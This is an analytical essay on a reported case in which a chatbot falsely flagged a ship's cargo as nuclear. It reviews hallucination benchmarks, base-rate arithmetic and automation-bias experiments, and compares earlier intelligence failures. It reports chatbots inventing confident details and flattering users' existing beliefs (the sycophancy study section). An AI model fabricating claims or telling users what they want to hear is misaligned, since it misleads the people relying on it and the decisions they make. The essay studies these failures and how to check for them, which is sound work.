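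Small error rates add up in the same way over a manifest. If errors are independent, a chatbot that reads each line correctly 98% of the time would make at least one mistake in about 55% of 40-line manifests (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

The wording of a question also affects the answer. *HalluScore* (2026), a test in Arabic, found that questions with false premises produced hallucinations in every model, while plain factual questions produced the fewest. A question about which items on a harmless manifest are for a nuclear program has a false premise.

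Chatbots do much better on some recent tests. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counted nine hallucinations from OpenAI's o3 in October 2025, but none from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) used a guessing game in which one model answers another player's yes-or-no questions about a short text. Five leading models answered wrongly in 0–3.5% of rounds. Claude Opus 5 did so in 3.3–20.8%, so a recent model from a leading company is not always reliable. The player asking the questions could not detect a wrong answer and kept asking questions that could no longer succeed.

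Fabrication has been more persistent in programming. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that 3.6–5.0% of the software packages named by five recent models did not exist, compared with 3.6% for the best model of 2024.

None of these tests measures how often a chatbot would misidentify a cargo, and their rates vary too much to average, but they do suggest which type of error is more likely. Hagar and colleagues found that chatbots given documents mostly erred by overinterpreting them, and dual-use goods are easy to overinterpret. The chatbot is therefore somewhat more likely to have misclassified a real item or misread an intercept than to have invented an item. That would change if the analyst asked a leading question about nuclear parts, which would resemble Roig's questions about things that were not there.

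### How much one warning is worth

Even an accurate tool gives mostly false alarms when it looks for something very rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one ship in 10,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapons program, and that a tool flags 90% of the ships that do and 1% of the ships that don't.

Out of a million ships, 100 carry such parts and the tool flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. A flagged ship therefore has a 90 in 10,089 chance of carrying the parts, or about 0.9%. The tool works fairly well, since a flag makes a nuclear cargo about 90 times as likely as before, but the chance is still small because it started at 0.01%.

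If a second check of the same quality makes mistakes unrelated to the first tool's, it flags 81 of the 90 ships with weapons parts and about 100 of the 9,999 without them, which raises the chance to about 45%. Asking the same chatbot again is not an independent check, because whatever caused its first mistake is likely to cause it again. If the second check repeats even half of the first one's false alarms, the chance rises only to 1.6%.

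| What happens after the first flag | Ships with weapons parts still flagged | Innocent ships still flagged | Chance that a flagged ship carries the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| AI rewrites the finding as a report | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| A second check repeats half the false alarms | 81 | about 5,000 | 1.6% |
| An independent second check | 81 | about 100 | about 45% |

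Having AI rewrite the first finding as a report adds no evidence, because the program would produce an equally polished report whether or not the finding was true. A reader who treats the chatbot's answer and the finished report as separate reasons for concern is counting the same evidence twice.

The starting figure matters as much as the tool's accuracy. Analysts seldom pick ships at random, and SOCPAC may already have had grounds to suspect this one. If one in 100 ships with a similar history carried weapons parts, a single flag would raise the chance to about 48%. Watching the ship closely would then make sense, but boarding a Chinese vessel would still be a gamble with roughly even odds.

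The 1% false-alarm rate may also be too low. If the tool flagged 5% of innocent ships, about the rate at which Roig's stronger models invented answers, a randomly chosen ship that was flagged would have about a 0.2% chance of being guilty. Reading the manifest is a better second check than another flag. A clear entry for a harmless product, with a known buyer who uses it, could settle the question in minutes.

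### Whether people catch the mistake

The chatbot's error became a military problem only because the analyst accepted it. Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, for decades, mostly in fields such as aviation and medicine. Horowitz and Kahn tested it with a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Kahn is the former Pentagon adviser who supports the department's AI expansion but wants better training against this bias.

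The researchers recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

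People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the advice was often right, so these rates show who relies on AI more clearly than they show who is misled by it.

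Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. This time they counted how often people followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where the picture held enough information to find the right answer. The cadets did so in 3.9% of all the rounds they counted, and the comparison group in 9.0%. In only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for practice scores, age and some other differences.

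This is fairly encouraging for the military, though it is not clear that training explains the difference. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would produce. The adjustment for practice scores should correct for some of this.

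Kahn and colleagues also report that people rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The figure probably overstates how much people distrust AI. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of every nine rounds came with AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have included it. The researchers counted 516, which therefore seem to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

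The cadets changed their answers about equally often on the advice of an AI (6.5%) and of a human analyst (6.1%). This is relevant to the cargo report because officers in other headquarters probably did not know that AI had helped to write it. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work, so automation bias is unlikely to explain why they believed it.

The cadets were also more responsive to claims about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing testing. This is sensible if the description is accurate. But a chatbot on a classified network has passed a security review, which a busy analyst could easily mistake for a test of its answers.

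Even if analysts rarely accept a chatbot's errors, false reports can still get through regularly. Suppose, for illustration, that military analysts ask chatbots 1,000 questions a month about suspicious cargoes, that 5% of the answers contain a serious error, and that analysts accept 8.3% of those errors, as the cadets did. About four false findings would get through each month. Low average error rates are therefore no argument against CNN's account of this case, which the public heard about because both the chatbot and the analyst had failed.

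### Fluent answers and official formats

Lillis and Cohen reported that, after the first answer, the analyst used AI to produce a standard intelligence report. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the official format of intelligence reports makes people less careful, though it seems natural that it would. The closest evidence concerns the style of chatbot answers and how people behave when they read them.

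False answers often come with convincing detail. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that were impossible to fulfil or involved nonexistent products. Of the resulting hallucinations, 66% were confident fabrications. The largest models added version numbers, quotations from imaginary manuals and tables of troubleshooting advice. Readers normally take such details as signs that somebody has consulted a source. In a cargo report, the equivalent would be an alloy grade or a part number.

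The three models with the lowest hallucination rates included a warning with 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. These warnings help later readers only if they remain when the text is rewritten.

People who use chatbots regularly may also check their answers less. Defense One described research from the Wharton business school in which users spent less and less time examining a language model's answers. Some followed the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

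*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines a related problem, in which a chatbot strengthens what its user already believes. The study used a classic puzzle in which participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to discover the rule behind them, which may be much broader than it looks. Someone who suspects "even numbers in order" and sees only examples such as 8, 10, 12 will become more confident without learning whether 3, 7, 20 would also fit. Ordinary chatbots tended to supply examples that fitted the user's guess. One likely reason is that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and developers train models on those ratings.

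An analyst who already suspected the ship could have had the same experience, with every follow-up question producing another reason to think the cargo was nuclear. But the researchers warn that their puzzle was abstract and had low stakes. Unlike the people solving the puzzle, an analyst also has documents that can contradict the chatbot.

### Which checks help

Among the tools that Hagar and colleagues compared, the one that attached citations to its answers made errors about a third as often as the others. The tools also differed in their models and in how they handled documents, so the citations may not explain all of the difference. Because 13% of that tool's answers still contained a hallucination, someone has to read the cited passages. Hagar and colleagues advise checking whether the claim is in the document and who made it, which is more useful than looking for wrong names or numbers.

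Software can do part of this work. Liu and colleagues used a separate model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to compare single claims with one document at a time. It found 90% of the conflicts in a set of known cases, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. Such a program would have checked the cargo report's claim that "these valves are for a nuclear weapons program" against the manifest and then against each intercept. If no document supported the claim, the check should have shown this before anyone released the report. It would not have helped if an intercept mentioned a nuclear program but concerned another shipment.

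Telling a chatbot to be careful does much less. Liu and colleagues tried two sets of instructions that asked for balanced answers. The share of claims with an unacknowledged conflict fell only from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4-Mini, and the stronger instructions raised it slightly for Qwen3-32B.

Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is not a good test either. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which that question alone made ten models change 46% of their answers on average. If the answer changes, the analyst learns that it is unstable but not which version is right. Getting the same answer again adds no new evidence.

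Temperature controls how much a model's wording varies, and engineers often recommend setting it to zero. Roig found that this gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations tested, but that higher settings produced fewer fabrications slightly more than half the time. Choosing a better model and giving it less text made much more difference than changing the temperature.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias, which found that the best designs push users to examine and independently verify the output. Explanations are less dependable because, if they are too simple or too demanding, they can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A chatbot's clear account of why a valve must be for a centrifuge could therefore do more harm than an answer with no explanation.

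Better chatbots may not solve this problem. An earlier review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 200 correct answers has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. A more accurate chatbot would still make fewer false claims, but an analyst's suspicion would become a less useful guide to which answers need checking. That is a reason to make checks compulsory when the consequences are serious.

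### From the laboratory to a wartime headquarters

The aircraft experiments differ from the analyst's situation in ways that could have shifted the results in either direction. Participants had only seconds to compare each picture with a guide to the aircraft, while the analyst presumably had at least a few minutes and could perhaps have opened the manifest. Participants also risked nothing, whereas the stakes of a report about nuclear weapons are very high. Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose.

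Other differences suggest that the experiments understate the risk. Participants had to commit to an answer before they received advice, so they had a judgment of their own to defend, whereas the analyst seems to have asked the chatbot first. Participants could also check a one-line recommendation against the picture in front of them. A chatbot supplies reasons, and checking them may mean reading several documents in a foreign language. Finally, cadets who have just done five practice rounds know roughly how good they are at the task, while few analysts have had their judgments about valves graded.

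The cadets were students in an introductory course, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the test with experienced officers and enlisted leaders. They also warn that an organization can cause the same harm even when the individual is unbiased, if its procedures call for more trust in an AI than its accuracy justifies. An experiment on individuals can't detect that, or show what happens when a report passes through several headquarters and each assumes the last one checked it.

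A test closer to this case would not be hard to run. Researchers could give working analysts a manifest, two intercepts and a chatbot's false claim that the cargo is nuclear. Half the analysts would see the claim as a chat answer and half as a formatted intelligence report. The researchers would then count how many in each group opened the manifest before passing the claim on.

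## Other false intelligence about cargoes, targets and events

US intelligence agencies misidentified cargoes long before chatbots existed, including one on a Chinese ship sailing to the Middle East. Such cases help show how much of the SOCPAC failure could have happened without AI. Useful points of comparison are where each error arose, who could have checked it, when somebody caught it and what it led to.

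### The Yinhe

In July 1993 the Chinese container ship Yinhe left China for the Persian Gulf. US officials said it was carrying two ingredients of poison gas, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, bound for Iran. China denied this. American planes and warships tracked the ship while diplomats looked for a Gulf port that would let it dock for an inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times article *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

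John Tkacik, then a senior China analyst at the State Department, described the affair in a 2001 interview excerpted in *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst, 2018). Tkacik and his colleagues thought they had "solid gold intelligence". It went to the White House in the president's daily briefing, and word spread that Tony Lake, the national security adviser, planned to stop the ship at sea.

When the Yinhe called at Singapore, customs officers tried to check the claim. They found the suspect container on the manifest, bound for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, but the containers stood so close together in the hold that nobody could open the doors. The officers had confirmed that the container existed and where it was going, but not what it held. Tkacik still mentioned the manifest in 2001 when explaining why Washington had doubted China's denials. An analyst who found a chatbot's suspect item listed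 on a real manifest could likewise mistake the listing for confirmation of the chatbot's claim.

The Americans also had to decide whether to ask China. The CIA worried that a warning would let the Chinese get rid of the evidence. Diplomats therefore first asked in general terms whether Chinese law allowed the sale of such a chemical abroad, and named the ship only after it had left Chinese ports.

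The US government believed the cargo was raw materials for chemical weapons, but Secretary of State Warren Christopher made a stronger claim in public. He said the United States had "reliable information that there are chemical weapons on board", as quoted in The Independent's *US cargo threat*.

China eventually agreed to a joint inspection at the Saudi port of Dammam. The inspectors checked about 600 containers and found neither chemical. The suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens. The State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but refused to apologize or pay the $13 million that China demanded, according to the South China Morning Post's *Yinhe incident shows US in a bad light*.

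Nobody has publicly established how the error arose. The State Department said the information came from several credible sources, and some officials insisted afterward that the crew had unloaded or dumped the chemicals on the way. Tkacik said the government never worked out whether China had planted the information or a container had missed the ship. He was recalling events from eight years earlier, and his dates are unreliable. He said the diplomats named the ship to China after it left Jakarta in late August, but the Los Angeles Times reported that China had already made the dispute public in early August. The result of the inspection is much more certain, because the State Department admitted it despite having strong reasons not to.

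### The aluminum tubes

In 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminum, a metal with both nuclear and ordinary military uses. On 10 April the CIA reported that the tubes had little use except in enriching uranium. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employ many of the government's nuclear experts, disagreed the next day. It thought the tubes were more likely to be for ordinary weapons such as rockets.

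The Energy Department's case soon became stronger. Iraq already had a rocket built from tubes of the same alloy, 81 mm across and 900 mm long, exactly the size it was now ordering. The CIA pointed to a centrifuge design from the 1950s with a similar inner diameter, but the Iraqi tubes were more than twice as long and their walls were more than three times as thick. The CIA also argued that Iraq was paying a suspiciously high price. An American manufacturer had quoted the Energy Department a higher price for the same tubes, according to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*.

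Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA issued at least nine more reports on the tubes, none with new evidence for its view. Most went only to senior officials, so analysts at other agencies could not challenge them. In September 2002 the CIA gave outside contractors its own file on the tubes, and a day later they endorsed its conclusion without consulting the Energy Department. Nearly all of these documents repeated one argument, so a reader who counted them would have wrongly concluded that support for the nuclear explanation was growing.

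In October the agencies issued a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, which staff had assembled quickly from existing papers. Most agencies considered the tubes compelling evidence of a revived nuclear program. The Energy and State departments disagreed about the tubes and explained why in text boxes. Administration officials played down these dissents when they argued for war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence*.

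Experts had therefore caught the error about two years before the invasion of March 2003, but it persisted. A presidential commission later found that the agencies' judgment about Iraq's nuclear program "hinged chiefly" on the tubes, in a passage reposted by OnTheIssues (2005). The WMD Commission recounted that investigators in Iraq found no evidence that the country had tried to rebuild its capacity to make nuclear weapons after 1991. The administration also cited chemical and biological weapons in its case for war, so the tubes did not cause the war by themselves.

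The tubes are probably the closest match for the cargo report if the Chinese ship was carrying dual-use goods. Their case also gives reason to doubt that a boarding would have settled the question. Authorities abroad seized a shipment of about 2,000 tubes in June 2001. Analysts could measure the tubes, and engineers spun one at 60,000 revolutions per minute, but the agencies still disagreed about what Iraq wanted them for. A boarding team can tell toys from chemicals fairly easily, but if it had opened a crate of valves on the Chinese ship, it might have learned little about who would use them.

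### A seizure that reportedly found military goods

Suspicion of a cargo going from China to Iran is sometimes right. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that US special operations forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean the previous month and seized cargo going from China to Iran. Unnamed officials said the goods could be used in Iran's conventional weapons, but could also have civilian uses. The forces destroyed the goods and let the ship continue.

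Here the boarding itself was the check, and it reportedly confirmed the suspicion. But unlike at Dammam, the only people known to have judged the goods were on the American side. Nobody can examine them again, so the evidence that the goods were for weapons is weaker than the evidence that the Yinhe's container held toys.

The seizure helps explain why officers would have found the cargo report believable a few months later. It was a good reason to watch shipments from China to Iran closely, but much weaker support for a claim about nuclear components, because the officials had described parts for conventional weapons.

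### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police, which covers the English city of Birmingham, made an error much more like the analyst's. In October 2025 it recommended keeping fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city council on such events, agreed on 16 October. On 24 October the police gave the group a written report that mentioned a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that a member of the force traced the false match to a search with the chatbot Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

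The false match reached the safety group eight days after the group had decided on the ban. The group meant to use the report to reconsider the ban, so the match could only have helped to keep it in place. The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) wrongly presents the false report as the reason for the ban.

AI probably did play some part in the original decision. The police wrote to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, found that the letter included questionable claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but that the commanders must have had them in mind.

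Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the 24 October report and linked only the football match to Copilot. The report said, for example, that Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river in Amsterdam. Dutch police said that one Maccabi fan had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also said that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, but the Dutch police said the number was 1,200. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits an existing belief, had shaped the force's case against the fans. The committee agreed, and later saw confidential evidence that a Copilot query had produced some of the main claims about Amsterdam. It is therefore unclear which errors came from people and which from Copilot, but the force would have done little to question a Copilot answer that made the fans look dangerous.

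The force's intelligence unit could have checked the report, but some of the material never went through the unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing the report. The safety group could have looked up the West Ham match in a minute. The committee criticized the group for not challenging the police more.

The Sunday Times questioned the report in late November. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee that the false match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI, and on 12 January, more than eleven weeks after the date of the report, he wrote to correct himself. The committee found that staff had not told him about Copilot, whose use was unauthorized, and that he had not intentionally misled it. A sincere official denial that a chatbot was behind the cargo report would also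 be weak evidence, because the official might not know, unless somebody had first checked the analyst's records.

According to *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (Wood, 2026), Guildford stepped down after Cooke's findings, and the force suspended Copilot. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

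### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) described the attack as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The information behind the strike had once been true. The site was originally part of an Iranian naval base, but a fence went up between the base and the building sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to The New York Times (2026). In 2019 a US analyst noted changes at the site, but in a software tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the building several times using seven-year-old pictures, but nobody updated its entry, according to The Decoder.

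The Minab error was different from a hallucination. When a chatbot invents a nuclear cargo, an analyst can catch the mistake by reading the manifest. At Minab, someone who checked the target against the database would have found it listed as a military site. Only newer information, such as a current satellite picture or a public map, would have exposed the error. The senators asked for an inquiry into both Minab and the ship, but the two failures need different remedies.

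Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software repeatedly prompted users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the prompts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). It is unclear whether commanders used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. If the sources are right, officers in a hurry might also have ignored a label saying that AI had helped to write the cargo report.

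AI's role remains in dispute. In March, officials reportedly thought the error was unlikely to have originated with AI (Orenstein, 2026, *When Intelligence Fails*), and Albergotti's sources blamed humans. By September, an unreleased Pentagon review had reportedly named overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed these findings from Bloomberg, though its headline mentions only AI as a cause.

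Both accounts can be true, because AI could have contributed to the mistake even if Maven, the military's targeting software, invented nothing. Albergotti described how Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. That can leave less time for someone to notice that a supposed naval building has new walls and its own entrance. Claude, used within Maven, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but it is unclear whether the school was among them.

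The Pentagon's report could settle some of this. Members of Congress demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Hegseth's advisers reportedly told staff that it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, citing Bloomberg). It is unclear whether the Pentagon has published it since.

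### Speed, checking and confidence

| Case | Where the error arose | Who could have checked | When somebody caught it | What it led to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yinhe | Several unnamed sources; cause unknown | Singapore customs, who could not open the container | Weeks later, at the inspection | A diplomatic dispute |
| Aluminum tubes | CIA analysis of real goods | The Energy Department, which did | A day later, but the CIA kept its view | Part of the case for war |
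| West Midlands Police | A Copilot search, among other errors | The force's intelligence unit | About a month later | More false evidence for an existing ban |
| Minab | An outdated target database | Target reviewers and commanders | After the strike | More than 150 deaths |
| Cargo report | A chatbot's answer, according to CNN's sources | The analyst, any reviewers and other headquarters | Shortly before the planned boarding | Preparations to board |

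The Yinhe and the tubes are good evidence that a false claim about a weapons cargo can reach the White House without AI. But AI may have reduced the work involved. The Yinhe claim drew on several sources, and analysts at several agencies spent over a year on the tubes. According to CNN, one analyst produced the cargo report by using a chatbot twice. If false claims become that easy to produce, reviewers will have more of them to catch, even if each one is no more convincing than before.

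Haste only partly explains these errors. In the Minab case, it reportedly led officials to skip a check that could have saved the school. But the CIA had 18 months between its first report on the tubes and the joint assessment, and it spent much of that time repeating its claim. The delay in the Yinhe case helped because people eventually opened containers. The lesson for a wartime headquarters is to spend whatever time it has checking the part of the claim most likely to be wrong. In the cargo report, that was the inference from the goods on the manifest to a nuclear weapons program.

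The failed checks all tested something other than the disputed claim. Singapore's customs officers confirmed a container number, the CIA's contractors reviewed the CIA's own file, and the reviewers at Minab compared a target with old pictures of it. The officials who stopped the boarding in 2026 apparently did better, since they tested the claim about the cargo itself.

Firmly worded claims were also unreliable. Christopher described suspected weapons ingredients as weapons, and the British police wrote of fans "setting fire to Palestinian flags" on the basis of one Dutch report of an attempt to burn a flag. At least one of these exaggerations, Christopher's, did not come from a chatbot.

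These cases can't show how often such errors happen, or whether AI makes them more common. Apart from the 2025 seizure, all of them became known because something went wrong, and the features they share may be just as common in accurate reports. If 80% of wartime reports are rushed, for example, about 80% of the false ones will be rushed too, even if rushing doesn't cause errors. A fair test would compare false reports with accurate ones from the same headquarters, written with and without AI. The military has the records to do this, but most are classified.
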